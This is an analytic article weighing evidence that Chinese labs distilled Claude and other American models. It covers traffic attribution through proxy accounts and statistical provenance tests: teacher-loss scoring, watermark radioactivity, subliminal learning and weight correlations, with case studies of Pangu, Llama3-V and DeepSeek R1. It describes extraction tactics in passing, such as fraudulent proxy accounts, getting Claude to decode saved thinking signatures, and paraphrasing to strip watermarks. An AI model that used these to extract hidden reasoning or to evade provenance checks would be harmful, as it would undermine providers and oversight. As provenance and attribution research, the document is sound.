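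A match with a named employee is the strongest of these signs, though an employee may use Claude without the employer's knowledge. That is plausible for a few hundred requests a day but not for a million. Timing is much weaker evidence, because many companies switch to a new model on the day it comes out. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions. Several signs that agree would justify that confidence, but Anthropic has not published the matches.

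Proxy services make attribution much harder because they mix many customers' requests. Anthropic described one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation with unrelated traffic. Demand for such services in China is large and mostly unrelated to training models. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, according to which proxy services openly sell access to Claude on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reported that Chinese developers want American models because those models are better at coding.

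Suppose a proxy service sends a million requests through 1,000 accounts, assigning each request to an account at random, and 30 percent of the requests come from a Chinese lab. Investigators tie 50 of the accounts to the lab because a researcher's name turned up in them. If they count everything sent through those 50 accounts, they get about 50,000 requests, of which only about 15,000 came from the lab. If they count everything the service sent, they get a million. The lab actually sent 300,000, so the first count is far too low and the second far too high.

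Anthropic reports that some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, but it does not explain how it divided the traffic. This is a problem for the largest of its counts.

It may have sorted the requests by their content. Alibaba's system allegedly added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Investigators can count requests containing that instruction whichever account sent them, which avoids the problem in the example above. But some proxy operators save their customers' exchanges and sell them, and one of them could add such an instruction to everyone's requests. To rule that out, investigators would need further evidence, such as a lab's internal file names in the same requests.

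Heavy, repetitive traffic from China is also not always distillation. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude played thousands of invented people. The company sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks through Chinese resellers, under a standing set of instructions. That is around 170,000 a day, close to Zhipu's average. The company was deceiving the apps' users, and Anthropic does not report that it trained any models.

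Logs can also show too little when a developer gets transcripts through resellers. If SenseTime bought transcripts, as Anthropic alleges, the requests came from ordinary customers and would not appear under SenseTime's name. China's Ministry of State Security warned about this trade on 8 June, writing that some transfer stations leak users' data and resell it, according to a translation in the newsletter Sinocism.

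### From a request to a trained model

A provider does not normally learn what a customer does with an answer. Some of the techniques Anthropic describes are exceptions, because the lab sent the saved material back.

Claude returns a code in place of its full reasoning. Anthropic calls this code a thinking signature, and its computers use it to look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, started new conversations and got Claude to turn the codes back into the full reasoning. A code from one conversation can appear in another only if somebody kept it, and Anthropic can see both conversations. Zhipu allegedly sent captured reasoning back to Claude for cleaning, and Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days. The claim that these three labs kept Claude's answers is well supported, provided Anthropic has identified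 the labs correctly.

According to Anthropic, Xiaomi replayed its own users' conversations through Claude, which shows that Xiaomi had saved those conversations. It is reasonable to infer that Xiaomi also saved Claude's new answers, since it would have had little other reason to send the conversations. The evidence against MiniMax in the September report is weaker. Anthropic says that a MiniMax shell company sells access only to American models, and infers that its purpose is to harvest customers' exchanges. The shell company's purpose could instead be to profit by reselling popular models at a markup.

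Labs train models on their own computers, but Anthropic may have seen some of this training through the programming work that SenseTime and Alibaba allegedly gave Claude. During this work, Claude would have read code and log files, which often contain the names of models. This may be how Anthropic can say that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, though it does not explain the basis for this claim.

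The dates complicate that claim. On 10 June, The Star reported that Qwen3.7 Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model on a public coding index. More than half of Anthropic's observation window came after that date, and exchanges from late June and July cannot have trained the version on sale in early June. Alibaba may have collected other answers before May, or used the later ones to update Qwen 3.7 or train its successor. Either way, the 151 million exchanges do not measure what went into the three models that Anthropic names.

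In February Anthropic made a similar claim about MiniMax, with better evidence about timing. It said it had detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model in question, and so had followed it from data collection to launch. That sequence is consistent with distillation, but also with a company using Claude for other work while building a model.

Anthropic has not published any of the records behind these claims, such as account names, network addresses or samples of matched requests, or any estimate of how often its detection software is wrong. It was more open about the dating apps, listing web domains, a network address and the names of the software packages so that others could investigate. It has some good reasons for the difference, because publishing its methods would help the labs avoid them and the traffic contains the private data of the labs' customers. Still, anyone deciding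 on a penalty could reasonably ask to see the records of a hundred randomly chosen accounts, with the reason for assigning each one to the lab.

### Papers, patents and job notices

The Reuters review of Chinese documents, which AsiaOne carried on 17 November 2026, differs from traffic records because researchers who publish a paper say themselves what they asked an American model, what they kept and what they trained. Nobody has to trace an account or trust an American company's logs to learn this.

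In an April 2025 paper, researchers at Alibaba described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring the answers, and training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide a programming problem, then using the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters also found Chinese companies that build software to automate distillation and employ specialists to prepare the training material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it repeatedly.

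AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that an earlier Reuters review found similar practices in more than 80 military papers and patents.

These documents are strong evidence that Chinese researchers, including some at an accused company, train models on answers from American models, but they are poor evidence for the alleged large campaigns. The one project for which Reuters gives a size used about 5,000 answers, while Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba involves around 30,000 times as many exchanges. Openly published research also doesn't show that anyone hid the practice, and a study of a small Qwen model doesn't show how Alibaba trained its best model.

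A paper can also name the wrong teacher model if its authors bought access through a proxy service. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, tested a proxy that advertised Gemini 2.5. It scored 37 percent on a set of medical questions, compared with 83.82 percent through Google's own API, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. The proxy had presumably substituted a cheaper model. A Chinese lab's notes or invoices that mention Claude would therefore not prove that the answers came from Claude.

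The NSA, CISA and FBI said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web pointed out that this does not mean the government directed them. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

The sources support the four claims to very different degrees.

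| Source | Requests were made | A named lab was behind them | The lab kept the answers | A released model learned from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Counts for three labs, without dates | Signs described, records withheld | Inferred from the type of prompt | Alleged, most directly for MiniMax |
| Anthropic, September | Counts and windows for five labs | Seven labs named, records withheld | Good support for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu | Asserted for three Qwen versions, in general terms for others |
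| Google, February | One campaign of over 100,000 prompts | No company named | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | No count for any lab | Six labs named, records withheld | Asserted | Asserted for several named models, with errors in the lists |
| Papers that Reuters reviewed | Small numbers, from the authors | The authors identify themselves | Yes, in the authors' own words | Mostly research models |

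### The replies

Chinese diplomats have rejected the accusations without discussing any of the figures. On 24 April, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the White House's allegations groundless and an attack on the progress of China's AI industry, Chen and Zhang reported. The Chinese embassy in Washington called them "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang responded to the September advisory in almost the same words as Guo.

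In July, Chinese officials told the Commerce Department that they were open to acting against any theft, which is hard to reconcile with these statements. The diplomats may mean only that nobody has stolen anything, which would be consistent with both positions, but they have not said so.

The most detailed Chinese rebuttal comes from Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. He told the Global Times in June that distillation is a common way to compress models and that Chinese companies had made their progress using lawful data. He also accused Anthropic of trying to distract from its own misuse of data, and the newspaper cited the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over training on authors' books. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it is not evidence about who sent the requests. Tian is not a neutral expert, and Anthropic accused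 SenseTime eleven weeks later.

The labs have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not answer the Global Times about the June letter, and The Next Web reported that none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment. This silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that faces possible sanctions has reason to keep quiet whether or not it did anything wrong. But it leaves readers with only Anthropic's account of the traffic. If Alibaba said, for example, that the accounts belonged to a proxy service with many other customers, Anthropic would have to show how it distinguished Alibaba's traffic from theirs.

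## Testing a model for signs of copying

A provider's traffic records show the answers it sent out, but not whether a lab trained on them. To find out, an investigator can examine the finished model. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and investigators can still test a closed model by asking it questions.

A provenance test looks for signs that a developer built a model from another model's weights or trained it on another model's text. Comparing the two models' weights can reveal a renamed copy. Distillation leaves evidence only in the student model's text and predictions.

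### Models that name the wrong maker

The simplest test is to ask a model who made it. *Just Ask* (2026), a study that used AI agents to draw out models' hidden instructions, recorded the answers of 41 models. Eleven (27 percent) named a company that had not made them. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic, and some gave different names on different attempts. The models that named Anthropic came from the Allen Institute for AI, ByteDance, the French company Mistral and the American startup Prime Intellect. Of the eleven models' developers, only StepFun is on the US agencies' list of distillers.

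A model may give the wrong name because its developer trained it on output from the named company's model, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo. The name can also come from ordinary web text, which contains many chatbot transcripts and articles about ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes a related mistake, in which a model refers users to another company's API or documentation, and attributes it to general training data that mentions popular services. One of the models that named DeepSeek came from TNG, a German company that builds models from DeepSeek's published weights, so the name was partly correct.

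Nobody has measured this test's error rate, because nobody outside the companies knows which of the eleven models were trained on output from the model they named. A model that names itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's output, since a developer can teach a model its own name with a handful of examples.

### Similar wording

When two chatbots share habits of phrasing, readers often take this as a sign of copying. An investigator can measure the resemblance by counting the short word sequences that the two models' answers share, or by using a program to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and then comparing the lists.

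*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both measures on students whose teachers were known. The researchers, from Berkeley, the University of Southern California and OpenAI, fine-tuned four small models on answers from three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. They then used each measure to pick the true teacher from four candidates, where guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Counting shared word sequences identified the teacher every time when it was Meta's Llama 3.3, a third of the time when it was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and never when it was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Comparing meaning identified it 100, 17 and 0 percent of the time, respectively.

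These measures can therefore do worse than guessing, because they consistently identify the wrong teacher. One reason is that models resemble each other even without copying. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) documents that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions, so a student that sounds like one chatbot will usually sound like several.

### How well a model predicts another's text

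A more reliable approach gives the suspect model text written by a candidate teacher and measures how well it predicts each next token, using the same loss as supervised fine-tuning. The loss is low when the model would have been likely to write the text itself, so a student should have an unusually low loss on its own teacher's text.

The loss alone is misleading, because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose a suspect model has a loss of 0.50 on teacher A's answers and 0.70 on teacher B's, and an earlier version of the suspect had losses of 0.55 and 1.00. The suspect has improved by only 0.05 on A's answers and by 0.30 on B's, so B is the more likely teacher even though the loss on A's answers is lower. Rawat and colleagues use this improvement as their score, and it identified the right teacher for all 19 students. The loss alone identified the right teacher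 for 29 percent of Llama's students and for none of the others. The improvement was detectable after a student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers.

The researchers then tried seven published models that had openly learned from DeepSeek's R1. With ten candidate teachers, the method chose R1 every time.

Investigators rarely know whether the true teacher is on their list of candidates, or whether there was a teacher at all. Rawat and colleagues therefore named the leading candidate as the teacher only if it beat the runner-up by a fixed margin on two separate sets of questions. This test caught 13 of the 19 students. It found all 12 students of the two teachers that write reasoning traces, but only one of the seven that had learned from Llama, which does not. To count false alarms, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and checked whether the test named one of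 the remaining candidates. It never did when they had set the margin using other students of the same teachers. When they set it without any examples from the teacher in question, the test named the wrong model in 5 of 19 cases. An outsider who investigates a lab for copying an unfamiliar closed model also lacks such examples.

The method also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. With only R1's final answers, it failed on all seven published models. Outsiders therefore cannot use it reliably on suspected students of Claude or GPT, whose full traces are hidden. Anthropic and OpenAI could run it on their own records, but others would have to trust the result. The method can also fail when custom instructions change the teacher's style. In that situation, it found the right teacher for two of four students, or three after a correction.

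Results on real models with unknown histories are harder to interpret. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025, matched R1 much better than any other candidate when the researchers compared it with its preview version from November 2024. The dates fit, since R1 came out in January 2025. R1's licence allows distillation, so this would not have been unauthorised. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the method ranked R1 and the QwQ preview highest, which taken literally would mean that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. But the researchers had no good earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison, so they used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. They also note that R1 and QwQ may have learned from OpenAI's o1, so the resemblance could come from a shared source.

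The researchers found a more specific sign for o1 and its successor o3, which often use unusual characters outside the basic English set. Models that learn from them tend to do the same. Four students that had learned from o1 showed this pattern clearly, as did DeepSeek's R1. But three of nine models that the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1 also showed it to a statistically significant degree, though more weakly. The researchers call it a cue, not standalone evidence.

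### Putting an error rate on the result

An accuser who wants a penalty needs to know how often the test would flag an innocent model. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, estimate this by building comparison models. They fine-tuned 50 copies of one small Llama model on reasoning traces from Qwen2.5-7B (the distilled group) and another 50 on reference answers to the same 500 questions (the independent group). For every question, they measured how well each copy predicted Qwen's trace. They then calculate how likely a suspect's result on that question would be if it belonged to the distilled group and if it belonged to the independent group. The suspect's score is the logarithm of the first likelihood divided by the second, and its total is the sum of its scores on all the questions.

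A single question says almost nothing. Tuned to flag 5 percent of innocent models, the test on one question caught 8.6 percent of the students. Added over 500 questions, the small differences separated the two groups completely. The probability that an innocent model would score as high as the suspect is then estimated as

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{M + 1}$$

where M is the number of independent comparison models and k is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect. With 50 comparison models and none scoring as high, p is 1/51, or about 2 percent. A claim that fewer than one innocent model in 1,000 would fail needs at least 999 comparison models. That is affordable with a three-billion-parameter model but not with one the size of a leading lab's.

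Chen and Du acknowledge this cost and two further weaknesses. The questions must be ones on which the suspect actually trained, and the comparison models must go through the same training as the suspect. A provider that has identified a lab's requests in its logs could supply the questions, but it would not know how the lab trained its model. Paraphrasing also weakens the result. Students trained on paraphrased traces still failed the test at the 5 percent level, but their scores moved toward those of the innocent models.

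Other tests compare outputs to find models that share weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, measured how often a suspect's outputs agree with those of the alleged original, and compared this with the agreement among unrelated models. Across more than 600 models of up to four billion parameters, 90 to 95 percent of the models the test flagged were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all derivatives. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test that needs only the suspect's written answers, so it could work on a renamed model behind an API, but it assumes that the suspect's provider does not know the test questions. Neither paper's experiments show how its test would perform on a student that has its own weights.

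### Watermarks in the teacher's text

A provider can also prepare evidence in advance by watermarking its model's output. In a common method, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is divided into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and the teacher slightly favours the green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but the key's owner can detect it by counting green tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a student trained on such text picks up the preference, and called this effect radioactivity.

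To test a suspect model for copying, the owner feeds it watermarked text and records which token it assigns the highest probability at each position. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a model that has not copied should favour a green token about 5,000 times in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A suspect that favours green 5,400 times is eight standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in a quadrillion tests.

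*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) tests whether a student model was fine-tuned on watermarked data. When 10 percent of the data was watermarked and the tester had the student's weights, the probability of the result arising by chance was below one in ten billion. Without the weights, the test still worked if at least 10 percent of the data was watermarked. *TextSeal* (2026) adapts the method to reasoning traces, using a teacher that watermarks its solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems.

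These probabilities rule out only coincidence. If customers publish a teacher's watermarked answers and a lab collects them from the web, the student can learn the watermark innocently, although web text would rarely make up a tenth of a lab's fine-tuning data. The test also works only if the teacher was already watermarking its answers when the lab collected them. A distiller can weaken the watermark by having another model reword the text, which changes the sequences of tokens that the watermark depends on.

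### Hidden traits

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model can leave traces in a student through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the experiment. The researchers told a model that it loved cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to cats, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining number sequences. The student then named cats more often when asked 50 questions such as what its favourite animal was.

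*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the original team found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also showed it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be weak or absent when labs retrain the whole model.

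The trait passes on reliably only if the teacher and student started as the same model. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), an instruction to love cats works much like adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations, and the student learns to add a similar set. Those numbers correspond to cats only in that model, because a model with a different starting point and pre-training represents cats differently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the slightly weaker claim that the effect appears most consistently between models with a common origin.

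Hidden traits are a poor test for the main accusations because the leading Chinese labs pre-train their own models, so a secret preference planted in Claude should not reach them through number sequences. The method could help show that one Qwen derivative had learned from another. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified inherited traits from the change in a student's weights, without access to its training data, but measuring that change required the base model.

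### Comparing weights: Pangu and Qwen

When the weights of both models are public, an investigator can compare them directly. In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI did this and accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling converts an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel sub-networks and uses only a few for each token.

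A language model processes text in successive layers, and each layer has four attention matrices, large grids of weights that determine how tokens affect one another. In Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, the group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix. For one kind of matrix, this gives a series of numbers, one per layer. They then measured the correlation between the two models' series:

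$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big((\sigma^A_1,\dots,\sigma^A_L),\,(\sigma^B_1,\dots,\sigma^B_L)\big)$$

where σ with subscript l is the standard deviation in layer l, A and B are the two models, and L is the number of layers. A value of 1 means that the two series rise and fall together exactly. For Pangu and Qwen, the four kinds of matrix gave 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Yoon and colleagues reported that most pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and concluded that Pangu came from Qwen.

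TMTPost (2025) reported that Huawei's published code still contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team, and ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) noted a former Huawei employee's claim that Pangu reused parts of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the day after the accusation appeared. It said Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It also said it had properly licensed and marked the open-source code it used, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported. That would explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse Alibaba's code without using its weights.

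A later study, *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), undermines the main statistic. It calculated the statistic for 27 pairs of models from different developers, with no common base model. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, the supposed upper limit for most models, and five scored above the 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model, for example, scored 0.952. HonestAGI's comparison group was therefore unrepresentative, and about one in five unrelated pairs would look as suspicious as Pangu and Qwen.

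At the other extreme, Chen and colleagues found that 20 models scored at least 0.997 against the base models that their developers had openly built them from. Pangu scored well below that, but this does not rule out copying. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights very little, whereas Huawei says that it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and a copy with that much further training might score lower. HonestAGI showed that a known upcycled model still resembled its original, but gave no correlation for it.

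Other weight comparisons separate the groups much better. One of them, HuReF, compares the directions of the weights. It gave values close to zero for the same 27 unrelated pairs, except for one at 0.385, while all 20 known derivatives scored at least 0.996. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines four such signals in a public tool. The tool picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives tested and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

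The Pangu dispute ended without a finding. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, Huawei stood by its denial, and no neutral party could rerun it. They built their tool partly so that anyone could rerun such an analysis in a future dispute.

### Comparing weights: Llama3-V and MiniCPM

An earlier dispute ended in an apology within a week. On 29 May 2024 a team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. The team said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4V and had cost only 500 dollars to train. The user pzc163 then pointed out on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, that Llama3-V had the same structure and code as a Chinese model, with some variables renamed. The two models also split text into tokens in the same way, including special tokens that the Chinese team had only just defined.

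The Chinese model came from OpenBMB, a group founded by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. OpenBMB found that Llama3-V's weights ran correctly with its own code after it changed the parameter names. It then tested whether Llama3-V could read characters written on bamboo strips more than 2,000 years ago. OpenBMB had trained its own model to do this, using scans that it had labelled itself and never published. On 1,000 of these images, Llama3-V gave the same reading as OpenBMB's model 87 percent of the time, while no other pair of models tested agreed on any. OpenBMB's model made 236 errors and Llama3-V made 194, and 182 of these errors overlapped. Only about 46 would have overlapped if the two models had made their errors independently. Hard characters could cause some overlap, but they cannot explain how Llama3-V learned to read the script. OpenBMB also added small random changes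 to its own weights, and the altered copy performed almost exactly like Llama3-V.

The Llama3-V team at first said it had taken the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, from an older OpenBMB model. pzc163 showed that the files differed and said the team had deleted the complaint. The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reports that on 2 June the students conceded that their architecture was "very similar". They soon apologised and withdrew the model. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) quotes them as saying that a third member had written the code and that they had failed to check its originality.

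### How innocent models fail

Most of the experiments above compare students with innocent models that had little contact with the teacher's text. In practice, innocent models have often had a lot of contact with it, in three main ways.

People post chatbot answers all over the web, and every large lab trains on web text. A model can therefore pick up another chatbot's name, style or even a faint watermark. Comparing a model with its own earlier version, as Rawat and colleagues do, removes some of this effect, because the earlier version was also trained on web text, but it cannot account for AI text that people posted between the two versions.

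Labs also buy or download training data. A supplier may have used GPT or Claude to write answers that it sold as human work, and public collections contain millions of answers from known models. If a lab fine-tunes a model on a public set of R1's answers, the tests will correctly suggest that the model learned from R1, even if the lab never sent R1 a request. The tests show whose text a model learned from, but not who collected it or whether the lab knew its origin. Traffic records are better evidence on both points.

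Tests for copying can also go wrong when two models share a source. If two labs each trained on o1's answers, their models will resemble each other, and a test that includes one of them but not o1 may wrongly identify it as the other's teacher. Developers who fine-tune the same open-weight model will also produce similar models, even if neither copied the other. Release dates can rule out some explanations, since a model cannot have learned from one that did not yet exist.

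### What a positive result proves

How much a positive result proves depends on three numbers: how likely copying was before the test, how often the test catches real copies, and how often it flags innocent models. Suppose other evidence puts the probability of copying at 30 percent, and the test catches 80 percent of copies and flags 10 percent of innocent models. Of 100 models in this situation, 30 are copies and the test flags 24 of them. It also flags 7 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged model is therefore a copy in 24 cases out of 31, or 77 percent. In general,

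$$P(\text{copy} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{s\,r}{s\,r + f\,(1-r)}$$

where r is the probability before the test, s is the share of copies caught and f is the share of innocent models flagged. If web text and bought data raise f to 40 percent, the test flags 28 innocent models along with the same 24 copies, and the probability falls to 46 percent. The accused lab would then be more likely innocent than not, despite the positive result.

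The table applies the same starting probability to the measured error rates.

| Test | Copies caught | Innocent models flagged | Probability of copying after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues, familiar teacher | 68% | 0 of 19, so possibly up to 15% | 67% or more |
| Rawat and colleagues, unfamiliar teacher | 68% | 26% | 53% |
| Chen and Du, training method known | 100% | 2% | 96% |
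| HonestAGI's correlation at Pangu's 0.927 | 80% (assumed) | 19% | 65% |

Chen and Du's result looks best partly because they tested under the easiest conditions. Their models that had not copied the teacher were trained on reference answers, but a real lab's model might have been trained on the teacher's text in a dataset the lab bought. Nikolić and colleagues report that a positive result is correct 90 to 95 percent of the time, but this figure holds only for their benchmark's mix of related and unrelated models.

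A second test helps if its errors have different causes from the first test's. If two independent tests, each with the 80 and 10 percent rates, both flagged a model, the probability would rise from 30 to 96 percent. If both flagged it because its training data included the same AI text from the web, the second would add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near 77 percent. When a model calls itself by another model's name and writes in that model's style, the two signs often have a shared cause of this kind.

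A single test can be enough if independently developed models almost never test positive. If only one such model in 1,000 could have read OpenBMB's unpublished bamboo characters, a positive result would raise the estimated probability of copying from 30 percent to 99.7 percent.

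## Two disputed models: DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both impressed outsiders on release and drew accusations of copying within ten days. American companies cite their own logs as evidence against the two labs, and outsiders have tested both models for resemblance to American ones, so readers can compare the two kinds of evidence.

### The first claims about R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on standard tests of mathematics and coding. On 29 January the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported the same week that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had seen people it believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024, and had alerted OpenAI.

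DeepSeek was building V3 and R1 that autumn, so the timing fits. But neither company published its evidence or a count of exchanges, and "might be linked" is a weak attribution. The data could also have been used to train a different model, or not used for training at all.

What R1 could have learned from OpenAI's answers depends on which model produced them. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces and showed users only a summary, so a lab that wanted to copy o1's reasoning would first have had to find prompts that exposed the traces or reconstruct them from the answers. GPT-4o's answers were easy to collect, but GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, so R1 could not have learned its main skill, reasoning, from them.

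OpenAI returned to the subject in a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security quotes a passage saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. This claim is more specific about people than the 2025 one, but it came 13 months after R1. It is weak evidence about how DeepSeek trained that model unless OpenAI says when the conduct took place.

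### Tests of R1's writing

Suspicion began with V3, before R1. When V3 came out in December 2024, TechCrunch reported that it had called itself ChatGPT in five of eight attempts. Web text in its training data could be enough to explain this.

In March 2025 the detection company Copyleaks published a more elaborate test. It trained three classifiers to recognise text by Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models, and attributed a text to one of these families only when all three agreed. The classifiers attributed 74.2 percent of R1's texts to OpenAI. They could not agree on 99.3 percent of the texts by Microsoft's Phi-4, which Copyleaks took as a sign that Microsoft had trained Phi-4 independently. But Microsoft's report on Phi-4 names GPT-4 as the model's teacher, so the test missed a publicly documented case of distillation. The R1 result therefore shows that R1's style is similar to that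 of OpenAI's models, but it doesn't establish where that style came from.

Rawat and colleagues' finding that R1 shares o1's unusual characters is more specific, but by their own account it is only a cue.

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. Sam Paech, a developer who runs the EQ-Bench tests of language models, compared the words the updated model favoured with those favoured by other models. He found that its vocabulary had become less like that of OpenAI's models and more like that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and he suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Google had shown Gemini's reasoning traces until about that time, so DeepSeek could have collected them directly.

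The US agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to late 2024 through mid-2025, which also fits this update better than the original R1. The Next Web lists the targets as Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models.

### DeepSeek's account in *Nature*

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, after review by eight outside experts. The paper reports that R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition. People then rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek began R1's training with those examples.

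On this account, OpenAI's text could have reached R1-Zero only through the base model. DeepSeek concedes that some of the web pages it used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It denies adding such answers on purpose. It also says that it stopped collecting these pages in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, so they cannot have contained o1's reasoning.

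When reviewers asked about copying, DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. As a check, it applied reinforcement learning to a seven-billion-parameter Alibaba model that predated o1, and the result beat GPT-4o on competition mathematics. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's reasoning. But he thought other labs' attempts to replicate the method showed that it probably worked well enough without that reasoning.

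The peer reviewers could judge whether the method was credible, but they did not have OpenAI's logs or all of DeepSeek's training data. DeepSeek's account also leaves open the possibility that R1 learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. About a quarter of R1's main fine-tuning set was ordinary, non-reasoning examples, some of them reused from V3's set. DeepSeek says its earlier model V2.5 wrote the non-reasoning answers in V3's set and people corrected them, but V2.5 could itself have learned from GPT-4's answers.

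### What the 5.6 million dollars paid for

DeepSeek's report on V3 gave a cost of 5.6 million dollars for that model's final training run. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the hours of chip time by an assumed rent of two dollars per hour. Many people took the figure to be the cost of R1, and it contributed to a fall of almost 600 billion dollars in the value of the chip maker Nvidia on 27 January 2025, a month after the report was published. The *Nature* paper later added a separate figure for R1, calculated in the same way.

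| Training stage | Chip hours | Cost at 2 dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
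| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The two totals add up to about 5.87 million dollars. They leave out salaries, chip purchases and failed experiments. DeepSeek's V3 report says its figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

According to The Next Web, the agencies object that the $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of data that DeepSeek acquired through "malicious distillation". The figure excludes all payments for data, so this omission is not evidence of distillation.

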